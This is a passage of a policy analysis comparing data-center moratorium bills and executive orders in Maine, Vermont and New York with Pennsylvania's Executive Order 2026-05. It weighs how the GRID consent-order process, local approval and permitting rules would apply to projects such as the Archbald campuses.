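Representative Melanie Sachs, who sponsored the bill, doubted that the Jay project was as far along as Mills believed. She told the House that some of its permits were for an earlier project that was not a data center, and that the state had not issued others. Sachs and her colleagues on the energy committee had asked for proof that the site would use little water and power but never received the details, according to *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto* (Budion, 2026). Mills wrote that Jay had worked on the project for two years, while Sachs said town officials learned of it only after she introduced her bill. An exemption that required developers to document their permits, water and power would have tested some of these claims.

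On 29 April, the House voted 72-65 in favor of overriding the veto, 20 votes short of the required two-thirds. The same day, Mills signed an executive order creating a 15-member version of the council, which allowed the study to go ahead without the pause. She had also signed a separate law that bars data centers from business incentives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

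Connecticut Public's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026) reported Sachs's warning that an ordinary bill introduced in 2027 could not take effect until that November. LD 307's pause would have been ending by then.

Pennsylvania legislators would probably face a similar dispute, because many towns in the state want to reuse abandoned industrial sites. A law that exempted one named project might violate the state constitution's ban on special laws, so a general exemption for old industrial sites would be safer.

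### Vermont's bill was not a pause

The Vermont bill that Scott vetoed on 28 May, H.727, would have set permanent conditions for data centers of 20 MW or more. Representative Kathleen James, who chairs the House committee that worked on the bill, described them in *Governor Scott’s misguided data-center veto* (James, 2026). Every such data center, wherever it was, would have gone through Act 250, Vermont's state review of large developments. The developer would have had to sign a ten-year contract with its utility, and state regulators would have reviewed it to protect other customers. The developer would have made an annual payment to help Vermonters cut their fossil fuel use and energy bills.

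Scott argued that Vermont could already prevent harm through Act 250, utility regulation, environmental permits and local zoning. He also worried that the bill would discourage semiconductor makers and other manufacturers that use a lot of energy. James replied that the bill regulated only data centers. In a letter printed in Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*, Scott suggested that legislators start again from the House's earlier version and make substantial changes.

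His argument about existing law would be weaker in Pennsylvania, which has no statewide land-use review like Act 250 and leaves most decisions about location to municipalities.

Vermont's Senate had passed H.727 by 26-3, and James said support in the House was nearly unanimous. But on 29 May, all 52 Republicans present in the House voted to sustain the veto. The override got 83 votes, seven short of the two-thirds it needed. Pennsylvania's House approved Friel's bill for local pauses by a wider margin, 201-1, but the Vermont vote suggests that such majorities can disappear once a governor objects.

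Vermont's moratorium bill, S.205, would have paused "AI data centers" above 100 MW until 1 July 2030, or for about four years, a year longer than the pause Gaughan called for. The bill was still in a Senate committee on 1 May, according to McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026), and the legislature's two-year session ended four weeks later.

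### New York's one-year bill

An early New York bill would have required the state to complete an environmental impact statement before lifting its moratorium and barred final regulations for at least three years, according to DLA Piper's summary. The bill that legislators passed on 4 June, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, would impose a much shorter moratorium of one year. It passed the Senate 44-16 and the Assembly 102-39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

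During that year, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation could not issue permits or other approvals to data centers of 20 MW or more. New York State Senate's *A. 11560* exempts renewals and modifications of existing permits, along with any data center that starts construction by the date the pause takes effect. It does not stop municipalities from issuing their own approvals.

The department would also have to report on data centers' use of electricity, water and land, their pollution and their health effects. The report would have to cover noise at regular intervals from each site's property line out to half a mile. That is much more specific than anything in Gaughan's letter, and the report would answer some questions that Archbald's council could settle only with forecasts.

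The bill's timing is a weakness. The pause would end one year after taking effect, but the final report wouldn't be due until 18 months after the bill became law. If both periods began when Hochul signed the bill, permits could resume six months before the report was due.

The bill also contains permanent rules. Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate rate class and charge that class the full cost of serving them. Data centers of 5 MW or more would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, and at least 90% starting in 2040. Developers of large sites would have to pay for improvements in the host community, such as water infrastructure or heat pumps for residents.

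Those additions may have slowed the bill. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, a member of Hochul's staff called it complicated and said an executive order was the fastest way to act. In early December, almost six months after the vote, Dalban reported that the bill was still on its way to the governor (*New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

Another firm, Hodgson Russ, had predicted in July that Hochul would veto the bill by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*). Both houses passed it with slightly more than the two-thirds of all members needed to override a veto, but those votes might not hold, since Vermont's House had also appeared to have enough for an override.

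### How Executive Order 62 works

Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July. It directs the Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications for new or expanded data centers that use or could use 50 MW or more, without approving or denying them. A developer that needs one of those permits cannot finish its project until the department resumes work on the application.

The pause covers only discretionary permits, which officials can refuse based on their judgment of a project. Developers can still get routine approvals, such as registrations and coverage under some existing general permits, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Local governments can still approve zoning and building permits.

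Applications that the department had judged complete before 14 July can also go ahead. Developers who had filed but whose applications were still missing information have to wait. Pennsylvania's Municipalities Planning Code, by contrast, protects developers from the day they file.

Unlike the legislature's bill, the order has no exemption for projects already under construction, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A company that had started building could be held up if it still needed a state permit. The pause probably doesn't cover permit renewals, but Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, advised companies to check with the department.

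The order counts facilities on the same site or on "contiguous sites" as one data center, which makes it clearer than SB 1359 about adjoining campuses like those in Archbald.

The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which works with the state's utility regulator, submits a final environmental impact statement and its findings. The department must hold a public hearing, and the statement must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Gaughan's first two requests covered similar topics.

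Hochul said the pause would last "up to one year," but the order sets no fixed end date. Kosek and Lee wrote that the impact statement was due within 12 months, but also called the one-year figure "a target." Foley & Lardner found no fixed deadline, and Davis Polk told clients that the department would hold their applications indefinitely. The 12-month deadline Davis Polk lists is for a separate report on water withdrawals.

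Tying the pause to the study means permits cannot resume before the research is done, as they could under the legislature's bill. But a slow agency could keep developers waiting for years. Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, a pause longer than a year would also improve a landowner's chance of winning compensation.

### What the New York pause has done so far

When Hochul signed the order, New York had four operating hyperscale data centers and pending applications for 39 more, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to the state's grid. It is unclear how many of those projects the order stopped, because some would never have gone ahead and others may not need a discretionary state permit.

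A headline in the trade publication Bisnow put the value of the halted projects at $10 billion (*N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development*, 2026). But Stream Data Centers' proposal for 2.2 million square feet of data center space at the STAMP industrial park in western New York was alone worth $19 billion (Orleans Hub, *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers*, 2026). Either Bisnow left that project out or the two figures measure different things.

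The day before the order, the hydrogen company Plug Power announced that it would still sell land to the developer Stream for $142 million, but that the two companies had moved the closing deadline to 31 March 2027 because of regulatory issues. Stream had already committed more than $21 million, according to WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026).

The delay began before the order, so it is better evidence of how companies react to the threat of a pause than to a pause itself. It suggests that a developer with money at stake may wait instead of leaving. The same two companies were about to close a land deal in Texas, but WSHU's report does not indicate that Stream was moving its New York project there.

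Other developers may avoid the order by building smaller data centers. Davis Polk suggested that clients consider redesigning projects to stay under 50 MW. Foley & Lardner warned that such projects could still be covered if a compromise between Hochul and the legislature set the threshold at 20 MW.

The order also told Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, to write a guide for towns negotiating with data center developers. The agency's July outline recommended a contribution of $1 million per megawatt of expected demand, which Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) described as much higher than usual.

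At that rate, the developer of the 1.6 GW Wildcat Ridge campus would have owed $1.6 billion, almost 16 times what Olyphant accepted for a different project. The rate is only a recommendation, and the final guide was due in September. A published state rate would still help a borough council with little experience of these deals, and the state could publish one without stopping any permits.

New York is a limited test of what a pause would do in Pennsylvania. Inside Climate News, citing the real estate company Cushman & Wakefield, reported that the New York-New Jersey market had 657 MW of data centers operating at the end of 2025. Virginia had 11,275 MW. Wildcat Ridge alone would have needed more than twice the New York-New Jersey total, so a Pennsylvania pause could affect far more construction.

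### How many other states tried

Legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states by August, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) listed about as many in June. Data Center Watch, in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, counted 14 in July. The totals differ because the groups counted at different times and may have defined a moratorium differently.

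Most of the bills made little progress. By 1 May, legislators had defeated moratorium bills in Virginia, New Hampshire and South Dakota, and bills in Georgia and Oklahoma had failed to advance. Oregon passed a narrower measure, a one-year moratorium on a property tax break for new data centers, which removes an incentive to build but does not stop construction.

Three weeks after Hochul's order, governors and legislators elsewhere were still hesitant to follow her, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), while most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Pennsylvania's municipalities cannot lawfully do the same after *Naylor*, so the state's decision matters more there.

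More statewide bills are likely in 2027. In July, New Mexico legislators were planning one (Davis, *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session*, 2026). In November, Colorado legislators were drafting one (Focal News, *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session*, 2026).

### Three years beside the pauses that advanced

| Measure | Data centers covered | Length | Who does the study | Status |
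|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | 20 MW and over | Until 1 November 2027 | A 13-member council | Vetoed; override failed |
| New York, A. 11560 | 20 MW and over | One year | Department of Environmental Conservation | Passed; unsigned in early December |
| New York, Executive Order 62 | 50 MW and over | Until the final impact statement | Department of Public Service | In force since 14 July |

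Both pauses that passed a legislature were for well under three years. The shorter terms may have helped them pass, but New Hampshire legislators rejected a one-year pause. Food & Water Watch, which also supports SB 1359, originally proposed a three-year pause for New York. After Hochul signed the order, the group's policy director, Mitch Jones, said he hoped the state would extend its pause to close to three years.

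Unlike the Maine, Vermont and New York measures, SB 1359 doesn't specify who must do the research, though its pause would last at least twice as long as Maine's. A Pennsylvania bill could combine the other states' approaches by ending the pause some months after a named agency finishes its study, with a fixed date as a backstop.

Pennsylvania would have to decide whether to pause local approvals too. LD 307 would have stopped them, but New York's order does not. If Pennsylvania had paused only state environmental permits, Archbald's council would still have had to hold its nine hearings on Wildcat Ridge and vote within the deadlines in the Municipalities Planning Code. Cornell Realty could have won its zoning approval during the pause and started building as soon as the state began issuing permits again.

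## What Governor Shapiro ordered instead

Governor Josh Shapiro signed Executive Order 2026-05 five weeks after Hochul paused state permits in New York. The order kept Pennsylvania's permits available. It applies mainly to data centers with peak demand above 25 MW. Their developers must get local approval before the state will issue environmental permits, and those who commit to the GRID requirements get a faster review. The order meets parts of Gaughan's five requests but none in full.

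### From Amazon to Archbald

In the summer of 2025, Shapiro was trying to attract data centers. He announced two Amazon projects, in Luzerne County's Salem Township and Bucks County's Falls Township, and said they would bring thousands of jobs and more than $20 billion of investment. Stacy Garrity, later his Republican opponent, welcomed them too, according to *Gov. Shapiro Signs Data Center Executive Order* (2026).

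Shapiro announced the GRID requirements, which were voluntary at first, in his budget address on 3 February 2026. Colby Wesner's group, Concerned Citizens of Montour County, later obtained emails between state officials and the industry. Wesner told reporters for WVIA's *Shapiro order* (2026) that officials had asked Amazon and the Data Center Coalition for input before the speech and had told them GRID was optional. This helps explain why some residents distrusted the standards, but it does not show that the industry wrote them, because governments often consult businesses they plan to regulate.

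The administration released the detailed standards on 27 May. Developers could apply for a GRID certificate, which gave access to the sales tax exemption, special tax zones and the state's Fast Track permitting program, according to Pennsylvania DCED's *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*. Developers who did not need those benefits could ignore the standards. Shapiro visited Archbald in late May and heard residents' concerns about the campuses planned there.

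By August, Shapiro was complaining of "an unacceptable number of speculative projects" since the Amazon announcement. Garrity said Shapiro had changed his position only because public opinion had turned. Shapiro was running for reelection, and E&E News' *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* called him a potential White House contender, so he had political reasons to change. But the number of proposals had also grown, and both may have influenced him.

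### How many projects the order could affect

On 12 May, DEP was considering permits for 17 data center proposals and knew of 34 others, according to PA Environment Digest's *DEP Considering Permits For 17 A.I. Data Center Projects* (2026). Three months later, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) cited reports of more than 100 proposals and stated that 20 had DEP applications.

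The governor's office gave different figures in a press release issued the same day, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order* (2026). Of 58 projects in contact with DEP, 15 had applied for at least one permit and five had received all the permits for their first phase. The totals would agree if the five were not included in the 15, but the wording is unclear. Shapiro's claim that five projects had the permits they needed to operate was too broad, because a campus built in phases may need more permits later.

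The new process applies to permit applications submitted after 18 August. About 80 of the 100 proposals had no DEP application by then, so they would fall under it from the start if their developers applied. Projects already under review are partly covered. *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*, by the industry lawyers Bockis, Dixon and Witmer, points out that any further application for the same project comes under the new process.

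### Two routes to a permit

A large campus usually needs several DEP permits, such as those for air pollution, stormwater and building near wetlands. DEP now handles the applications differently depending on whether the developer signs a consent order and agreement, a contract with the agency that commits the developer to the GRID requirements and sets penalties for breaking them.

| Stage | Developer signs | Developer does not sign |
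|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Notifies DEP, meets with its staff and signs the agreement | No extra steps |
| DEP starts its review | As each application arrives | After all local approvals and any required water or wastewater authorization |
| DEP issues permits | One by one, after all local approvals | After it has received and reviewed every application |
| State programs that guarantee timely decisions | Clock starts after local approvals | Excluded |

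If local approvals took two years and DEP's review took one, a developer who signed could finish both in about two years because they would overlap. A developer who did not sign would need at least three years and could not start work under an early permit while DEP reviewed the rest.

The order lets developers apply without a binding commitment to GRID, but they wait longer than those who have made one. The press release describes the order as stricter than it is. According to its opening, DEP will evaluate applications only from developers who have made that commitment.

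One condition for those developers may be circular. DEP cannot start reviewing their applications until the project has any wastewater discharge authorization it needs, but DEP issues some of those authorizations itself. *DEP's Oversight of Data Center Development* lists permits to discharge cooling water among the agency's responsibilities. DEP would presumably review the discharge permit first, but the order has no exception that allows it to.

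### What local approval means

Shapiro told developers to get the community "where you want to build to say 'yes.'" Local officials still have to allow data centers somewhere and approve a project that meets their ordinance, even if they oppose it. E&E News therefore overstated their power when it reported that the order would effectively halt any new project they opposed. An approval that a developer won in court, or by default after a missed deadline, would probably also satisfy the order. If Cornell Realty won its appeal over Wildcat Ridge, the order would not let Archbald block the campus a second time.

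Under the order, developers can no longer collect state permits before the local vote and use them to pressure the township, according to *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order* (2026), a guide for communities by the environmental groups Fair Shake and PennFuture. The order should also keep developers from clearing land under a state permit before that vote, which could matter on a wooded site like Wildcat Ridge.

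The drawback is that a council may have to vote before it knows what DEP thinks of the project. Bockis and colleagues question whether that serves the state's duties under the Environmental Rights Amendment. In Archbald, the developer's air expert told the council to rely on a DEP permit that did not yet exist. Under the new order, other councils will be in the same position. When a developer signs, DEP can at least begin its review before the vote, and a council could ask DEP what it has found so far.

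### What developers have to promise

DEP published a 33-page template for the consent order on the day Shapiro signed the executive order. Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) has the fullest summary of the template's terms. DEP may change these terms for individual projects.

The strictest terms concern electricity. A developer must build, bring or buy enough new generating capacity to meet the project's full peak demand, generally in the same part of the PJM grid, and enough new energy to cover its yearly use. The developer must also pay for the grid upgrades the project requires. At least 10% of the project's electricity must be "clean firm energy" from Pennsylvania starting in 2027, rising to 14.5% in 2030 and 32% in 2035, though a developer can make a payment instead. At full power, Wildcat Ridge would have needed about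 4.5 terawatt-hours of this energy a year from 2035.

Accounts differ on what counts as clean firm energy. Fair Shake and PennFuture give nuclear, hydroelectric and geothermal power, and fossil fuels with carbon capture, as examples. Bockis and colleagues describe it as renewable energy or battery storage. Utility Dive reported that Shapiro's examples were solar, advanced nuclear and batteries. Developers will need to check the definition in their own agreements.

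On transparency, the May standards call for disclosure of the permanent occupant's name, the expected peak demand, the yearly water use and the water's source. Archbald's council had trouble getting the occupant's name for Wildcat Ridge. The template also requires more public meetings than the law does, and comments from residents on noise, views and building design.

The employment terms are easier to meet. A developer must invest at least $250 million, create 200 construction jobs at prevailing wages, and within four years create 50 permanent jobs that pay at least 125% of the state's average wage. A single large data center building employs about 50 people, so a 14-building campus should easily meet the permanent jobs requirement. The yearly payroll must be at least $1.5 million, which is $30,000 for each of the 50 workers and less than the wage rule already requires.

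Developers must also offer a community benefit agreement to both the host municipality and the county. That would give Lackawanna County's commissioners a place in negotiations, which they don't have under zoning law. The agreement template sets no minimum payment, so a county or borough could still get a poor deal.

For backup power, the template allows batteries or other zero-emission systems, or generators with the equivalent of Tier 4 controls, the strictest federal standard for diesel engines. The developer must limit generators to emergencies and legally permitted testing, and install at least three air monitors whose readings the public can see. It must use closed-loop cooling and recycle water only "where feasible." These terms might not have changed Wildcat Ridge much, since Cornell had already said it would use such generators. But the monitors would have provided data to test the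 rival health forecasts.

Morgan Lewis reports a suggested penalty of $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day for breaking the main energy promises. For a 1.6 GW campus, that would be $40 million to $160 million a day. Bockis and colleagues give the same dollar range but don't mention that it is per megawatt. The template lists the amounts in brackets because DEP expects to negotiate them, and developers will surely try to lower them.

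### Where Shapiro can only ask

Shapiro can direct DEP, the Department of Revenue and other agencies under him, but the Public Utility Commission is independent. He therefore ordered Mark Szybist, his special counsel for energy affordability, to "advocate" before the commission on electricity rules that would apply to every data center.

Szybist must seek rules that make utilities cut power to data centers before other customers in an emergency, unless a data center has secured new capacity for all its demand. He must also argue that data centers should pay their own connection costs and their share of PJM's backstop purchase, and that other customers should not have to cover the costs if a data center goes bankrupt. The commission can reject any of this. Its chairman, Steve DeFrank, praised the order and said that "growth should pay for growth," but his statement does not commit the commission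 to a vote.

The consent order may provide some of the same protection sooner. A developer can show that it is paying its share with a utility contract at least as strict as the commission's model tariff, according to Morgan Lewis. That could bind a developer to the tariff's terms even if the local utility had not adopted them. Fair Shake and PennFuture warn that a developer might negotiate weaker terms.

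### The order beside Gaughan's letter

Gaughan first asked for a study of the combined energy and water use of all projects in a region, but the order does not commission one. It tells DEP to notify operating data centers that the July budget law requires them to file annual reports. These will include their water use on the busiest day of each month and a forecast of the next year's demand. Those figures would help a future study. But the Better Path Coalition and No False Climate Solutions PA (2026), which oppose the industry's expansion, asked Shapiro what good a report is if it arrives halfway through the following year.

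DEP must also examine whether its rules adequately account for several backup generators running at one site or at neighboring sites. This is the closest the order comes to a cumulative review, and it is relevant to Archbald's adjoining campuses. However, the review covers only generators, and it would produce a recommendation for new rules, not an estimate of pollution in any particular place.

Gaughan's second request was for an evaluation of how data centers affect the environment and land, especially old industrial land and fragile ecosystems. DEP must recommend any new environmental regulations it thinks data centers require, but it does not have to assess those places. The GRID standards require developers in the most protected watersheds to help pay for monitoring and offsetting habitat damage. The order does not address building over old mines.

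Shapiro partly met the third request, for uniform standards on siting, setbacks and infrastructure. GRID makes developers pay for the electrical infrastructure they need. On siting and setbacks, the Department of Community and Economic Development will only write optional "best practices" for municipalities. Fair Shake and PennFuture advise municipalities not to wait for these, because a developer who files before the local rules change is entitled to the existing ones.

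Shapiro addressed taxes, Gaughan's fourth request, through the sales tax exemption. New applicants must meet the GRID requirements, and the Department of Revenue now requires a signed consent order as proof. The department can also take back the benefit if a company breaks its promises. Shapiro's order doesn't create an impact fee or revenue sharing, which would require a new law.

Gaughan's fifth request was a ban on the nondisclosure agreements that keep local officials from telling the public about a project. Shapiro told reporters that he was forbidding developers to use such agreements, but his order forbids them only for agencies under the governor. Township supervisors and county commissioners, the officials Gaughan was worried about, can still sign them.

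### How well the order would hold up

No statute requires data centers to meet the GRID standards. The House passed a bill to write them into law, but the Senate never voted on it. The lack of legislation does not expand Shapiro's legal authority, but when asked about acting alone, he said it had left him with "no other option," Power Magazine reported.

To support the local-approval rule, the order cites a section of the Municipalities Planning Code under which state agencies "shall consider and may rely upon" local plans and zoning when they review permits. This gives DEP a good reason to consider a township's zoning, but it is less clear that DEP can refuse even to open an application until the township has acted. John Quigley, a former head of DEP, told the Altoona Mirror that the question of the governor's authority "isn't necessarily set" (*New Shapiro order could face challenges*,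 2026).

Bockis and colleagues note that some permitting laws require DEP to decide within a fixed time, which may be the order's weakest point. If DEP let an application sit because the developer had not signed the template, or denied it without a review, the developer could argue that the agency had broken the law. The order applies only "to the extent permitted by applicable law," so a statutory deadline should prevail. Developers who sign the template give up the right to challenge its contents, so a lawsuit is more likely to come from one who refuses.

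Shapiro or a later governor could rescind the order at any time. Shapiro won a second term in November, so an opponent is unlikely to be able to rescind it before 2031. Consent orders that developers have already signed would probably survive, though a less interested administration might not enforce them. Residents cannot sue to make DEP follow the order, because it creates no enforceable rights.

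Some developers can avoid GRID altogether. The permit rules do not apply to projects of 25 MW or less, and the order, unlike New York's, has no provision for adding together neighboring buildings or phases. The tax exemption has no such threshold, so a company that kept a project small might still need a consent order to claim it. In a September presentation, Pennsylvania DEP said the order does not apply to related infrastructure that is not itself a data center. It may therefore not cover a separate gas plant supplying a campus, which Senator Katie Muth's SB 1359 would have paused too.

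A developer whose project exceeds 25 MW and has local approval can also refuse to sign and wait. Spotlight PA's *Shapiro's data center standards aim to raise the bar for developers* (2026) carried an alternative headline saying that bad actors could still skirt the rules but Shapiro was "betting they won't." That bet is reasonable for companies in a hurry. Fair Shake and PennFuture say each day a data center does not operate can cost millions of dollars in lost revenue. Delay would matter less to a speculator who had no tenant and was mainly holding land.

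Some projects that were underway can get an easier version of the consent order. If a developer had applied to DEP by 18 August and had a binding agreement for electric service or transmission, an addendum can replace part of the energy obligations. That is fair to companies that planned under the old rules, but it weakens the order for the projects most likely to be built.

### Objections from both sides

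Tamara Misewicz-Healey of Stop Archbald Data Centers called the order a "sales pitch." She told WVIA, "We want a moratorium," and said opponents had already made this clear many times. She thought Shapiro should have held a public forum first, and found nothing in the order that gave her "comfort or protection." Under the order, DEP could still permit all six campuses proposed in Archbald if they got local approval, and no agency would have to study their combined effects first.

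The Better Path Coalition and its partner asked Shapiro what a neighboring town could do about an approval it opposed. They also worried that DEP might issue permits as soon as a council voted yes, which would force residents to fight two appeals at once. This could happen because a developer who signs can have its permits ready to issue. The groups wanted written answers by 3 September, but it is unclear whether they got any.

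The administration's general answer is that GRID commitments are now legally enforceable and that Pennsylvania can protect residents while remaining "open for business." Rob Bair of the building trades council praised GRID as reasonable and measured, and Dawone Robinson of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) called the order "a strong start." In May, however, NRDC had argued in *Governor Shapiro Releases Key Details on "GRID" Principles* that the most effective safeguards would have the full force of law.

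Marcellus Drilling News' *Shapiro EO Slams Brakes on PA Data Centers, Gas Plants Too* (2026) said Shapiro had "just destroyed" the state's AI data center industry. Trent Cotney, a construction lawyer, told Construction Dive that he expected the order to slow some projects, especially at first, but did not see it as a ban. His forecast fits the order's text better, since developers who reject GRID still have a route to a permit.

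Lawyers who advise developers mostly object to the delay. Bockis and colleagues note that lenders often want to see environmental permits before they finance a large project. A sound project may therefore struggle to raise money while it waits for a council to act, though the wait could also expose a speculative project that has no tenant or financing. They also worry about stormwater, which both municipalities and DEP regulate. If a township approves one design and DEP later requires another, the developer may have to go back to the township.

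### Since August

The parts of the order that Shapiro could carry out himself took effect quickly. Two projects in western Pennsylvania lost their Fast Track status on the day he signed, Marcellus Drilling News reported. McClure, Jones and colleagues (2026) told clients in *Pennsylvania's Data Center Executive Order Ties Compliance With State's GRID Requirements* that GRID projects could rejoin the program, but the order excludes all data centers. DEP published its map of proposed projects, and a few days later the state opened a website where residents can report concerns about them. The Department of Revenue had changed its tax guidelines by 26 August.

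It is unclear whether any developer has signed a consent order or withdrawn because of Shapiro's order, or whether anyone has sued over the new process. At least two developers kept going in Lackawanna County. Corscale held its open house for Project Gravity in October, and ERCOR Triboro agreed to pay Olyphant $101 million in November. Both still had reason to seek local approval, which Shapiro's order had made more valuable.

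The first consent orders will show how much of the template DEP is willing to negotiate away. Bockis and colleagues expect these orders to influence later ones, so a weak first agreement could lower the standard for other projects. DEP may not publish the agreements, so residents may have trouble checking them. In that case, Fair Shake and PennFuture suggest requesting them under the Right to Know law.

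Gaughan's view of the order is also unclear. WVIA's report on the signing did not quote him, though it quoted Misewicz-Healey and State Representative Kyle Mullins, who called the order "strong and robust." The following month, the county commissioned a study of the campuses' combined effects, which the order had not directed any state agency to study.
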